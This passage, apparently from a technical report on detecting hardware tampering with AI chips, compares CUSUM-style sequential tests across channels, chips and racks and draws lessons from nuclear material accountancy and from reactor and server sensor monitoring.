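Summing the channels works well if they all shift. If tampering moves only one of ten independent channels, the other nine contribute mostly noise, and the sum still tends to fall. The alternative is to run a separate CUSUM on each channel and raise an alarm when the largest crosses the threshold. Each channel can then account for only a tenth of the permitted false alarms, so its threshold has to be higher.

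A search over every combination of channels, with one CUSUM for each, falls between these two approaches. Ten channels have only 1,023 combinations, which is easy to compute, but a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Halme and Koivunen describe this exponential growth as the method's main drawback. The table compares the average delays for ten independent channels in the fleet example. The two rough figures are estimates of when the first of several CUSUMs would raise an alarm.

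| Channels that shift by 0.25 | One CUSUM on the sum | Largest of ten CUSUMs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 days | roughly 220 days | at most 63 days |
| 5 | 303 days | roughly 260 days | at most 122 days |
| 1 | about 820 years | 408 days | at most 556 days |

For ten channels, the full search seems the best choice unless the verifier has a good idea of what tampering would look like. Running a CUSUM on the sum of the channels alongside the ten separate CUSUMs is simpler, but it helps little when several channels shift and others don't. If the allowed false alarms are split equally between the sum's CUSUM and the ten separate ones as a group, the delay is at most 43 days when all ten channels shift and 430 days when only one does.

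Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, compared similar rules on simulated data from a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. The plant had 14 residual streams, 13 from individual vessels and one from the overall material balance. They ran a CUSUM on each stream and recorded its highest value in each accounting period. One rule raised an alarm if the largest of the 14 values was too high, and the other did so if their average was too high. They paired each rule with another test that carried evidence from one period to the next, and used simulation to set the thresholds for an overall false alarm probability of 5% a year.

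The largest value was better than the average at detecting a loss from the input vessel alone, but the average was better when the loss was spread over all 13 vessels. The simulated losses lasted a single time step, so this result doesn't show which rule is better for protracted losses, which Burr and colleagues consider very difficult to detect. The simulation also shows why local channels are useful. The overall balance had a standard deviation of about 0.70 units a day, compared with 0.04 for the input residual, so noise in the overall balance can hide a loss that is obvious at the input.

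Burr and colleagues argue that no test can be the most powerful for every way of diverting material. They accept tuning a system to a list of important scenarios if it keeps some chance of detecting the others. For chips, the list might include a tap on a link, a replaced power regulator and altered firmware, each with its own expected pattern of shifts. Running one CUSUM per scenario would take far fewer tests than searching all combinations, and an inspector could infer a likely cause from which CUSUM raised the alarm. However, nobody has yet measured most of these patterns.

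### Many channels at once

When there are many channels, a common shortcut is to add up their separate CUSUMs. Xie and colleagues note that this also suits changes that reach different sensors at different times. For example, an owner's device might draw power from the first day but cause errors only after its connector wears. Adding CUSUMs also limits the harm from a forged channel. Because a CUSUM cannot fall below zero, forged low readings cannot cancel the evidence from honest channels, as they can in a sum of log-likelihood ratios. To stop forged readings from causing an alarm, the verifier could wait until several CUSUMs have crossed their thresholds, a rule that Xie and colleagues also describe. This would slow the response to tampering that affects only one channel.

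Recent work has looked for rules that can detect changes affecting either a few streams or many. Chen, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated 100 independent streams, some of which shifted by 0.5. They calculated a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each stream, ranked the statistics from largest to smallest, and added them up with weights that increased down the ranking, so the largest statistic received the smallest weight. Shiryaev–Roberts statistics grow exponentially with the evidence, so a single large one can otherwise dominate the total.

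The table shows some of the mean delays that they found, in readings, at an average run length of 1,000:

| Weight | 3 streams shift | 20 streams shift | 50 streams shift | 100 streams shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + rank) | 47.2 | 28.4 | 21.9 | 17.6 |
| rank | 47.4 | 25.4 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| rank² | 59.8 | 26.1 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| rank⁴ | 108.0 | 42.9 | 16.0 | 7.8 |

None of the weightings was best in every case, and choosing the weights automatically remains future work. Weighting by the rank itself seems a sensible compromise, since it is never far behind the best when few streams shift. But all these rules are slow when every stream shifts at once. The combined shift is then 5, and a CUSUM on the plain sum would detect it in one or two readings.

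Not knowing the size of each shift has a cost too. Halme and Koivunen report a lower bound on the evidence that any rule must collect if the shifts in K channels are unknown. For an average run length of γ, it is roughly

ln(γ) + (K/2) × ln[ln(γ)],

apart from a constant. With γ = 3 million, the logarithm of γ is 14.9. The extra term is 1.4 for one channel, 13.5 for ten and 135 for a hundred. The bound describes the limit of very rare false alarms, so these figures are only a guide. Still, they suggest that adding channels without any idea of how tampering affects them can cost more evidence than the channels supply.

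Halme and Koivunen also compared six procedures on 100 streams, keeping the combined shift the same but spreading it over 1, 25, 50 or 100 of them. Procedures that suppress weak evidence from individual streams detected the change fastest when only one stream shifted. As the change spread to more streams, a CUSUM that shrinks its estimates of all the shifts towards zero became more competitive. Halme and Koivunen suggest running one procedure of each type in parallel, although the theory for such combinations still needs work.

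### Crosier's multivariate CUSUM

Ronald Crosier proposed a different approach in 1988. His CUSUM keeps a running sum for each channel and lets the data determine the direction of the shift. *Online network monitoring* (2020) describes it as one of the widely used multivariate versions. Let S be the list of running sums and x the list of new residuals. At each reading, the monitor

1. adds the new residuals to the old sums, giving S + x;
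2. calculates the length of the result, C = √[(S + x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(S + x)];
3. resets all the sums to zero if C is at most k, and otherwise multiplies S + x by (1 − k/C);
4. raises an alarm if the length of the new S exceeds h.

For example, take two independent channels with k = 0.5. If the sums are 1.2 and 0.4 and the new residuals are 0.8 and 1.1, adding them gives the vector (2.0, 1.5), which has length 2.5. The monitor then multiplies both sums by 0.8, which shortens the vector by k to 2.0 without changing its direction. The new sums are 1.6 and 1.2. Clean residuals point in random directions and largely cancel out, while a lasting shift keeps adding to the sums in the same direction.

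Burr, Jones and Wangen (1994), in *Multivariate Diagnostics and Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Safeguards*, tested this CUSUM on a simulated system of three tanks with five measured variables each. They used simulation to set the thresholds so that every test had an average run length of 200 readings. Crosier's CUSUM was the most powerful test for detecting leaks. The least sensitive test added up the size of each deviation and ignored its direction. In one check, however, an ordinary CUSUM that monitored only the leaking tank's volume beat all the others, so it is still better to monitor a specific variable when you know where the change will appear.

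The three-tank simulation also showed that trying to conceal a leak can make it easier to detect. Crosier's CUSUM took an average of 151 readings to detect a small leak from the third tank. When water replaced the missing liquid, the volume looked right but the concentrations and density did not, and the average fell to 81 readings. An owner who hides a device's power draw by giving the chip less work runs a similar risk if the verifier also measures how much work the chip completes.

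### Pooling chips in a rack

An owner who wants to divert a lot of computing power may have to modify many chips, and the verifier can then combine evidence across them. Suppose each rack holds 50 chips and the owner shifts one residual by 0.25 on every chip in a rack. If the chips fluctuate independently, a CUSUM on the rack's total detects this in about 7 days instead of 334.

Residuals from chips in the same rack may be correlated, because the chips may share coolant, power supplies and drivers, and they often work on the same training job. A correlation of only 0.05 raises the detection delay to 20 days, and 0.3 raises it to 77. A pooled monitor also accumulates evidence of innocent changes as quickly as evidence of tampering, so a driver update that shifts every chip by 0.25 looks exactly like tampering with the whole rack.

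The peer comparison described earlier removes the shared noise but misses tampering common to the whole rack, so tampering with more chips can take longer to detect. With ρ = 0.3, tampering with all 50 chips takes 77 days to detect, whereas tampering with half of them would take about 16 if the verifier knew which half and compared it with the other. Pooling doesn't help against an owner who modifies a single chip, because the rack's total then shifts by only 0.035 of its standard deviation if the chips are independent. The verifier therefore needs a separate CUSUM for each chip as well, and has to divide the permitted false alarms between the chip and rack levels.

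### Different sampling rates and missing readings

A chip might report its power every minute, pass an attestation once a day and answer a timing challenge once a week. In a 2015 paper, Burr and colleagues suggest two ways to align such streams. The verifier can repeat the latest value of each slow stream until a new one arrives, or aggregate the fast streams to the rate of the slowest.

If a weekly residual enters a CUSUM every day, the monitor counts the same evidence seven times. Aggregating the faster channels into weekly values avoids this but delays the response to a large, sudden change. If the channels are independent, the verifier can avoid both problems by adding each log-likelihood ratio when the reading arrives and nothing in between. If the channels are correlated, the verifier must compute the weights from the covariance of the readings that are present.

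The same method handles missing data if readings go missing at random. A network failure then reduces the evidence but doesn't bias the sum. If the owner can withhold readings, the verifier should count missing readings as a separate channel, as with attestations.

Sometimes the verifier can read only a few channels at a time, for instance because an agreement limits access to the data. Under a simple rule from Halme and Koivunen, the verifier follows one channel until its CUSUM returns to zero, then moves to the next. When the change affects only one channel, this rule is close to optimal in the limit of rare false alarms.

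That guarantee is of little use for a large fleet and a weak signal. A CUSUM designed to detect a shift of 0.25 spends about six readings on a clean chip on average. At 1,000 readings a day, one pass through 100,000 chips would take about 600 days. The rule would also move on from a chip with that shift about five times out of six, because random variation returns the CUSUM to zero before enough evidence builds up. Rotation is more practical for a handful of channels on one chip, or for shifts large enough to show within a few readings.

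## What nuclear material accountancy found

Nuclear material accountancy is the closest precedent for a tamper monitor. A plant's owner might secretly remove plutonium for weapons (diversion), and inspectors must judge from noisy measurements whether any is missing. Most of the statistical work concerns reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid to recover its plutonium and uranium. Their inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or, in much of Europe, Euratom.

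### The material balance

The accounts cover a defined area of the plant, such as a group of tanks, over a balance period. They start with the material in the area at the beginning, add what came in and subtract what went out. This gives the amount the area should now contain. Subtracting the amount that measurements actually find gives the material balance:

MUF = I(begin) + T(in) − T(out) − I(end),

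where I stands for inventories and T for transfers. MUF is short for material unaccounted for. If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 48 kg, it should hold 102 kg. If measurements find only 99 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

If every measurement were perfect and nothing were missing, the MUF would be exactly zero. In practice, every term in the balance has some error. Because a balance combines many measurements, the total error should be roughly normally distributed. Annibal (1990), in *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy*, found the normality assumption reasonably valid for 100 balances from part of the Dounreay reprocessing plant in Scotland.

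The standard deviation σ of the error determines how large a loss must be for the accounts to reveal it. A common goal is to detect a loss with 95% probability while accepting a 5% probability of a false alarm each year. As Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, a test only for losses has a threshold of 1.65σ when the false alarm probability is 5%. For the MUF to exceed that threshold 95% of the time, the true loss has to be another 1.65σ higher, at 3.3σ.

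### From correlated balances to independent residuals

The closing inventory of one period is also the opening inventory of the next. If the plant measures it 2 kg too low, the first balance shows a false loss of 2 kg and the second a false gain of 2 kg. Neighbouring balances are therefore negatively correlated. If the transfers in a period have an error variance of σ_T² and each inventory has one of σ_I², then

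variance of each MUF = σ_T² + 2σ_I²,

covariance of neighbouring MUFs = −σ_I².

The correlation lies between 0, when transfer errors dominate, and −0.5, when inventory errors do.

To remove the correlation between MUF values, inspectors put their variances and covariances into a matrix Σ. They then subtract from each MUF its predicted value given the earlier ones, and divide by the standard deviation of what remains. The nuclear literature calls the result SITMUF, for standardised independently transformed MUF. When nothing is missing, these values behave like the residuals of an untampered chip, so Page's test applies to them unchanged, usually with k = 0.5.

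For example, suppose σ_T is 1 kg and σ_I is 2 kg. Each MUF then has a standard deviation of 3 kg, and neighbouring MUFs have a correlation of −0.44. If the first MUF is 3 kg, the second should average −1.3 kg when nothing is missing, with a standard deviation of 2.7 kg. If the second MUF is 1 kg, its residual is (1 + 1.3) / 2.7 = 0.87, although 1 kg is only a third of the 3 kg standard deviation.

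This negative correlation makes a lasting shift easier to detect, whereas positive correlation between chip readings makes it harder. When the balances are summed over several periods, the errors in every inventory except the first and last cancel, but the losses accumulate. In the example, a loss of 1 kg per period shifts each raw balance by 0.33 standard deviations. It shifts the residuals by 0.33, 0.54 and 0.69 standard deviations in the first three periods, and eventually by almost 1.

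Calibration errors have the opposite effect. A miscalibrated instrument repeats much the same error in every balance until someone recalibrates it. Suppose each month's transfers have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 kg and a calibration error of the same typical size. Over a year, the random part grows to √12 × 2 ≈ 7 kg and the calibration part to 12 × 2 = 24 kg. Including calibration errors in Σ keeps the false alarm rate correct but can't restore the sensitivity, because a steady loss of 2 kg a month looks just like a miscalibrated instrument.

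### Closing the accounts more often

Traditional accounts close once or twice a year. Near-real-time accountancy closes them far more often, perhaps daily, and relies on measurements or estimates of the material still in process. According to Annibal, the first experiments at commercial reprocessing plants began in 1980, at Tokai in Japan and at Dounreay.

More frequent balances need a higher alarm threshold. With a threshold of two standard deviations in either direction, 20 independent balances have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduces that chance to about 5%.

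Software for these calculations soon followed. *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* (Beedgen, 1987) describes PROSA, a program from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany that ran on an IBM personal computer. The user entered a series of MUFs, the matrix Σ and the false alarm probability allowed for the whole series. PROSA then simulated loss-free series to find thresholds for three tests. The first used the running total of the MUFs. The other two, Page's test and the similar power one test, used the independent residuals.

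The running total was poor at detecting late losses because it also contained the errors of all the earlier periods. In a simulated plant with 23 balance periods, it had only about an 11% chance of detecting a loss of 30 kg of plutonium in the last period. The power one test added little to Page's test, so Beedgen planned to replace the power one test with GeMUF. GeMUF uses the MUFs as an estimate of the loss pattern, much as the GLR test estimates the shift from the data. It detected the 30 kg loss in the one simulated series that the paper shows, but a single success is weak evidence of its detection probability.

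PROSA also raised alarms when nothing was missing but the error model was wrong. In one simulation, the model assumed random and systematic errors of 0.3% in the input measurements, while the simulated errors were 1%. Page's test and the running total both far exceeded their thresholds. With the correct errors in the model, neither raised an alarm. Beedgen saw this as a useful way for operators to check their measurement models, but an alarm can also occur because an inspector underestimated the instruments' errors.

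Annibal discusses a comparison by Leitner and colleagues that shows how average run lengths can mislead. They set every test to an average of 100 balances between false alarms and ran it for 23 balances. A threshold on independent residuals has a 21% chance of a false alarm over those 23 balances. The running total had a 74% chance, because successive totals are strongly correlated and a minority of very long runs raised its average. Annibal therefore preferred to compare tests by their false alarm probability over a whole series of balances.

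In practice, near-real-time accounts still depend on shortcuts. Burr and colleagues (2015) describe the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, where instruments read tank levels every few seconds but the operator measured plutonium concentrations much less often. The operator closed full balances less than once a week and, in between, made roughly daily estimates based on the density of the solution. *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues, 2015) reports that the operator at Rokkasho in Japan flushes out the plant for a physical inventory once a year and closes an interim balance every month. A few randomly chosen vessels are due for sampling every ten days.

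### A loss that straddles two years

The annual clean-out is a convenient time to test for missing material, since most of the material is then in an easily measured form. But a diverter can exploit a fixed date by spreading a loss across two accounting years. Burr and colleagues calculate that an annual test detects a loss of 3.3σ within one accounting year with a probability of 0.95, where σ is the standard deviation of the annual balance. If the diverter instead spreads the same loss evenly over months 7 to 18, each year's balance contains a loss of 1.65σ. This equals the test's threshold, so each test has a 50% chance of missing the loss. The probability that both miss it is 0.25, which lowers the detection probability to 0.75.

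Page's test has no accounting year to exploit. Burr and colleagues applied it to independent residuals with k = 0.5 and an average run length of about 20 years, which roughly matches a false alarm probability of 5% a year:

| Loss | Annual test | Page's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3σ, spread evenly over months 7 to 18 | 0.75 | about 0.79 |
| 3.3σ, all in one balance period | 0.95 | about 0.99 |
| 1.65σ, all in one balance period | 0.50 | about 0.96 |

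Page's test has its greatest advantage in the last row. Measurement errors accumulated over a year hide a loss of this size half the time, but the errors of a single month are much smaller.

A scan statistic, which computes a sum for every run of 12 consecutive months, did best on the straddling loss. It detected the loss with a probability of 0.95, as if the accounting year had started with the diversion. But this scan assumes that the loss lasts exactly 12 months. An inspector would not know the duration and would have to search over many. Burr and colleagues find Page's test more convincing for the wide range of patterns that a diverter could choose.

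They also tried combining a continuous Page's test with an annual cumulative test. The combination detected the straddling loss with a probability of 0.88, with thresholds they chose arbitrarily within the 5% limit on false alarms. It is unclear whether the annual test helped, because the paper compares this result with two different figures for Page's test alone, 0.79 and 0.89.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the paper reports simulations of 10,000 and 100,000 runs. Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012), in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, also give 0.79 but note that the result depends on how the designer limits false alarms. A rough calculation for monthly balances gives between 0.80 and 0.85. Page's test therefore probably improves on the annual test's 0.75, though by an uncertain amount.

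### Avenhaus and Jaech's objection

In 1981, Avenhaus and Jaech argued that more frequent balances are not always better. If a diverter wants a certain total amount within a year and spreads the losses to make detection as hard as possible, a single test at the end of the year is more likely to detect the diversion than any scheme of tests during the year.

The argument starts from the best test for a known loss pattern. If μ lists the loss in each period and x lists the observed MUFs, that test compares

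μᵀΣ⁻¹x

with a threshold. For a given total, the pattern that makes even this test weakest is proportional to the row sums of Σ. The diverter takes more in periods whose errors contribute more to the uncertainty of the annual total. With this pattern, μᵀΣ⁻¹ gives every period the same weight, and the best test is simply the sum of all the MUFs. That sum is the annual balance. Since the annual test depends only on the total loss, it also performs equally well against every other pattern within the year.

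In the earlier example with σ_T = 1 kg and σ_I = 2 kg, the row sums are 5 for the first and last periods and 1 for all the others. The diverter would therefore take five times as much in each of those two periods as in any other, when the errors in the opening and closing inventories help hide the loss.

Frequent testing lowers the chance of detecting a diversion, by an amount that depends on the test. Suppose a year has 12 independent monthly balances and the diverter spreads a total of 3.3σ evenly over them. If the inspectors test each balance separately, they need a threshold of 2.63 monthly standard deviations to keep false alarms at 5% a year. They then have about a 44% chance of detecting the loss, compared with 95% for the annual test. Page's test has a much better chance than 44% because it adds up the evidence from successive balances.

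Annibal cites a reply by Jones showing that carefully designed near-real-time accountancy is only slightly worse than annual accounts even in the worst case, and is likely to raise the alarm much earlier. The IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within one month, so an annual test with a better detection probability could still detect a diversion far too late.

Jones also proposed running two Page's tests at once, one with a large k and a small h to catch abrupt losses, and one with a small k and a large h to catch protracted losses. This became a common recommendation, and Cipiti and colleagues use such a joint test in their simulated plant.

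Another limit of the objection is that it assumes the diversion fits within the accounting year, which a straddling loss does not. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) compares the two approaches over one and two years and concludes that tests without fixed decision dates suit near-real-time accountancy. In their overview, however, Burr and colleagues say that near-real-time accountancy is no panacea, because a single yearly test is still better at detecting a slow diversion within the year. They still consider frequent accounts valuable because they detect a one-day loss much better.

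The 2012 slides by Burr and colleagues separate frequent measurement from frequent testing. More measurements reduce the random error, and inspectors can collect them without making a decision after each one. The slides also suggest monitoring individual tanks and waste streams, where a small loss stands out. Their simulation of a plant with seven tanks shows both the benefit and the cost. It combined 19 residuals, of which three were material balances and most of the others came from the tanks and waste streams. The detection probabilities below are for a false alarm probability of 5% per 30 days:

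| Simulated loss | All 19 residuals | Three material balances only | Level of one tank between transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, from that tank | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Very large, spread over all tanks | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A large loss here is about 3% of the material that passes through in 30 days. With the combination in the table, the probability of detecting a very large widespread loss fell from 0.95 to 0.32, although according to the slides, such process data can be designed to reduce detection of widespread losses only minimally. The later simulation with 14 streams used CUSUMs instead and showed a similar trade-off between detecting local and widespread losses.

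### The limit of scale

Measurement errors usually grow with the amount of material, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, its benchmark for what a diverter would need for one weapon, is 8 kg. In their 2015 paper, Burr and colleagues consider a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a σ of 0.3%, which they regard as reasonably small. That is 24 kg, so the smallest loss that meets the detection goal is 3.3 × 24 = 79 kg, or about ten significant quantities. (The paper prints 92 kg, apparently by mistake.)

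An annual test at this plant would have less than a 10% probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg, hardly more than the 5% false alarm probability. To meet the goal for 8 kg, σ would have to fall to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the year's throughput.

Older estimates were worse. Lyman (2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*) cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the plant at Rokkasho, in which the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg if the input measurements had an uncertainty of 1%. The IAEA's standard value for the uncertainty of a balance at a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001.

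Lyman, a long-standing critic of plutonium reprocessing, argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms to improve detection. But loosening the threshold would not solve this problem. In the 24 kg example, raising the false alarm probability from 5% to 20% a year increases the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss only to about 30%.

More frequent balances help if the diverter acts quickly, because less material passes through in each period. Miller showed that weekly physical inventories could reveal an abrupt loss of 8 kg at a large plant. But a physical inventory takes about a week, so a working plant would have to estimate much of the material in process, and those estimates have errors.

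### THORP, a signal that came late

The THORP plant lost a large amount of plutonium in 2004 and 2005 without anyone diverting it. A pipe that fed an accountancy tank, where the plant measured incoming plutonium, cracked and later broke. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that the leak may have begun in July 2004 and that the pipe had a major break around 15 January 2005, when the recorded temperature in the sealed cell and the level in its sump rose quickly.

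Staff found the leak on 20 April 2005. By then about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had collected on the floor of the cell. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* puts the plutonium in it at around 160 kg, while Lyman gives 190 kg. Either figure is at least 20 significant quantities.

According to Lyman, the first sign of the problem came in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards department noticed an anomalous shipper-receiver difference. This is the difference between the plutonium that arriving fuel should contain and the amount the plant measures. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* also says accountancy calculations revealed the problem, but dates this to April.

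The leak's location probably contributed to the delay. Liquid escaped before it reached the accountancy tank, so a balance that started from that tank's measurements could not show the loss. The shipper-receiver difference could show it, but it depends on estimates of the fuel's contents from reactor records and calculations. Cipiti and colleagues describe the high uncertainty of these estimates as a continuing limitation of accounts at the front end of a reprocessing plant.

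THORP's operator, BNFL, stated jointly with Euratom in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy at the plant was fully operational. After the leak, BNFL said in its own review that the accounts were not designed to track material on a "more real time basis". Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. The two statements could also be compatible if the frequent balances covered only the part of the plant after the tank.

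Better statistics might have given an earlier warning, but the plant also responded slowly to the evidence it had. More than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown, according to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the company's inquiry. The inquiry concluded that staff might have recognised the problem months earlier if they had questioned abnormal results and followed the sampling procedures. Lyman adds that Euratom could run its own tests on process data, but there is no indication that its inspectors noticed the leak any sooner.

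### Tokai, plutonium that had not gone anywhere

The opposite problem arose at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, which made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operators noticed that unusually large amounts of powder were sticking to the equipment and collecting in cracks and corners. The industry calls such material "holdup." It remains in the plant, but the inventory measurements miss it, so it counts as material unaccounted for.

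Lyman reports that by 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, or roughly 1 kg a month if it accumulated steadily. The operator had installed a system to measure holdup inside the sealed gloveboxes, but its uncertainty was about 15%. For 69 kg, that is about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Even if the operator had measured holdup equal to the entire MUF, the measurements could not have ruled out the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb.

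The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the gloveboxes and recover the powder for laboratory analysis. The operator refused until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut down the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF had fallen to less than 10 kg.

A sufficiently sensitive Page's test would have raised an alarm as the holdup grew, but no threshold could have distinguished this innocent change from a steady theft of the same amount. Only physically recovering the material showed that it had not been stolen.

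The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003, Japan reported that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained, nearly 3% of the total. A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal cladding left over from the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium. Lyman questions how Japan could give such precise figures, given the uncertainties in measuring waste. The decay, at least, was predictable, and it shows that accounting for even a conserved quantity requires a correct model of what happens to it over time.

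### What carries over to chips

In a nuclear plant, conservation of matter sets the expected balance at zero, and inspectors need to estimate only the errors around it. No such law gives the correct power draw or response time of an untampered chip, so an error in the baseline acts like a calibration error that nobody can correct by checking records.

A power balance comes closest to a conservation law. The verifier could measure the power entering the board and subtract the power delivered to each known component. A foreign device that drew power from the board would then appear as power unaccounted for. But the board's regulators also lose power, and because their losses depend on load, temperature and age, the verifier would still have to estimate them with a fitted model. A tap that drew its power from elsewhere would not appear in the balance.

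Fixed accounting years would have the same weakness in chip monitoring. If a verifier judged each chip on its total evidence once a year and then started again from zero, an owner could split the tampering between two years. Continuous CUSUMs avoid this. Jones's pair of tests is a simpler version of the three CUSUMs designed for shifts of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Avenhaus and Jaech's argument applies less neatly because it assumes that the diverter wants a fixed total. That assumption would fit an owner who needs a certain amount of unreported computing and can spread it over time. If the residual shifts in proportion to the hidden work, halving the shift and doubling the duration halves the verifier's total evidence. An owner who has attached a device to a data link has no fixed total to reach and usually wants the device to keep working, so the evidence continues to grow.

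How much scale limits detection depends on what the verifier measures. If it had only a total for 100,000 chips, such as their combined computing output, with a standard deviation of 0.3%, a loss would have to equal the output of about 1,000 chips to meet the 3.3σ goal. Reading each chip separately avoids this limit, but plutonium in solution can't be divided into items to measure this way. The verifier still needs a way to resolve any alarms.

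At Tokai, the annual inventory could not resolve the discrepancy because it relied on the same instruments that had missed the powder. A verifier who checks a suspicious chip by taking more readings from the same sensors could have the same problem. Testing the chip on separate, trusted equipment would be more informative, but the verifier would need to obtain the right to remove it from service before a dispute arises.

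## What industrial and server monitoring found

Sequential tests have also long been used to monitor factories, reactors and computer servers, where changes come from faults and nobody gains by hiding them. Page devised his test for production lines, where a worker measures a few parts at regular intervals.

Quality engineers divide monitoring into two phases. In Phase I they collect readings and investigate any that fall outside provisional limits. If they find a cause, such as a worn tool, they fix it, discard the affected readings and recalculate the mean and standard deviation. In Phase II they hold those values fixed and test new readings against them. After an alarm and a repair, the sum restarts from zero. A verifier could copy this procedure, but in Phase I it would often have to rely on the chip's owner to explain odd readings.

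Factories can also tolerate frequent false alarms. With one sample every hour, day and night, the pair of CUSUMs with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises a false alarm about every 19 days and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about ten hours. This trade-off is worthwhile if checking a machine takes a few minutes. On 100,000 chips with one reading a day, the same settings would produce about 215 false alarms daily.

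### Paired sensors in a reactor

In the 1980s, Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois began applying the SPRT to sensors at its Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho. Humenik and Gross (1989), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests for Reactor Signal Validation and Sensor Surveillance Applications*, worked with detectors for delayed neutrons, which can reveal a break in the metal cladding around the fuel. The test used the difference between the readings of two detectors measuring the same process. A change in the reactor moves both readings and largely cancels out, while a fault in one detector moves the difference away from zero but doesn't show which detector has failed.

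They set both error probabilities at 0.1%. On real detector data, the test took about 15 readings to detect an offset of one standard deviation and about 59 to detect one half that size. At six readings a second, which they describe as common, these take roughly 3 and 10 seconds. The methods then in use often took two to ten minutes.

These results come from only 700 readings, taken during one brief, steady test in May 1988. The SPRT raised no false alarms when there was no offset, but the data allowed only about 45 tests of 15 readings each. Even with a true false alarm probability of 6%, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in sixteen. There is even less evidence for weak shifts. A test designed for an offset of about a fifth of a standard deviation took 166 readings on average to clear a healthy pair, compared with a theoretical 307. Only about four such tests fit into 700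 readings, and the average may exclude any that ran out of data.

### Estimating each sensor from the others

Few sensors have a twin. Argonne's later system, the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), replaces the twin with an estimate calculated from many related sensors. Argonne National Laboratory describes the procedure as follows:

1. During training, the user records all the sensors together across the normal range of operation, and the software keeps a representative selection of these records.
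2. During monitoring, MSET finds the combination of stored records that best explains the current readings. This combination supplies an estimate for every sensor.
3. Subtracting each estimate from the actual reading gives a residual for each sensor.
4. An SPRT checks each residual for a change in its mean or variance.

Suppose the stored records for a chip include 500 watts at 60 °C and 600 watts at 66 °C. If the chip now draws 550 watts at 66 °C, the best combination of records will probably put the temperature closer to 63 °C, leaving a residual of up to 3 degrees. The residual may be smaller because the combination is also fitted to the high temperature reading. Tampering that moves several readings together, much as a slightly heavier workload would, might leave almost no residual.

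Argonne tested MSET at the Crystal River 3 nuclear power station in Florida. A pressurizer level sensor there had become slow to respond, though its readings still looked normal. MSET detected the problem about three months before the plant's operators noticed it. MSET also found a small discrepancy in a coolant flow channel that nobody could see in the plotted data. Staff examined the instruments, found a deteriorating component and replaced it.

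These examples are impressive, but they come from the developer. *Application of a model-based fault detection system to nuclear plant signals* (1997), a joint paper by Argonne and Florida Power, likewise uses plant data to illustrate the method's sensitivity. To judge the three-month lead time, a verifier would also need to know how many alarms were false.

### From reactors to servers

According to Oracle's history of the technology, Kenny Gross, MSET's lead developer, left Argonne for the server maker Sun Microsystems in 2000. Oracle acquired Sun in 2009 and continued the work. *Advanced Electronic Prognostics Through System Telemetry and Pattern Recognition Methods* (Lopez, 2007) describes how Sun combined MSET and the SPRT with software that continuously collected telemetry from its machines.

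In *Spectral Decomposition and Reconstruction of Telemetry Signals from Enterprise Computing Systems*, Gross and Schuster counted more than 1,000 physical sensors in a high-end server, measuring temperatures, voltages, currents and vibration. They sampled a Sun F15K with 72 processor modules every 30 milliseconds, both idle and under a typical load, taking 16,384 readings over about eight minutes in each recording. They examined how well the signals suited an SPRT but did not measure the false-alarm rate on the servers. They cited earlier reactor results as evidence that preparing the signals their way reduced false alarms.

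The faults Sun looked for can resemble tampering. Urmanov and Bougaev (2009), in *Prognostics in Data Centers*, show the voltage at a faulty connector drifting slowly upward. Cracked solder joints open and close as temperature and load change, much like an intermittent bypass. A chip monitor sensitive enough to detect an owner's careful modification would presumably detect these faults too.

A more recent paper, *A Comparative Study of Oracle's Anomaly Detection Solution and Modern Alternatives* (Gerdes and Wang, 2025), compares MSET and an SPRT with several neural-network methods. Gerdes and Wang both work at Oracle, which sells MSET. They used synthetic signals, data from eBay's application servers and two sets of measurements from water-system testbeds. None of these datasets contains GPU telemetry.

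The eBay data had 26 variables, with 13 weeks for training and eight for testing. Precision is the share of flagged readings that were anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous readings that the method flagged. MSET's precision was about 1.5 times that of an LSTM, a common type of neural network for sequences, but its recall was lower by a similar margin. This may be a good trade-off for an alarm system, since an investigator needs only one alarm per fault.

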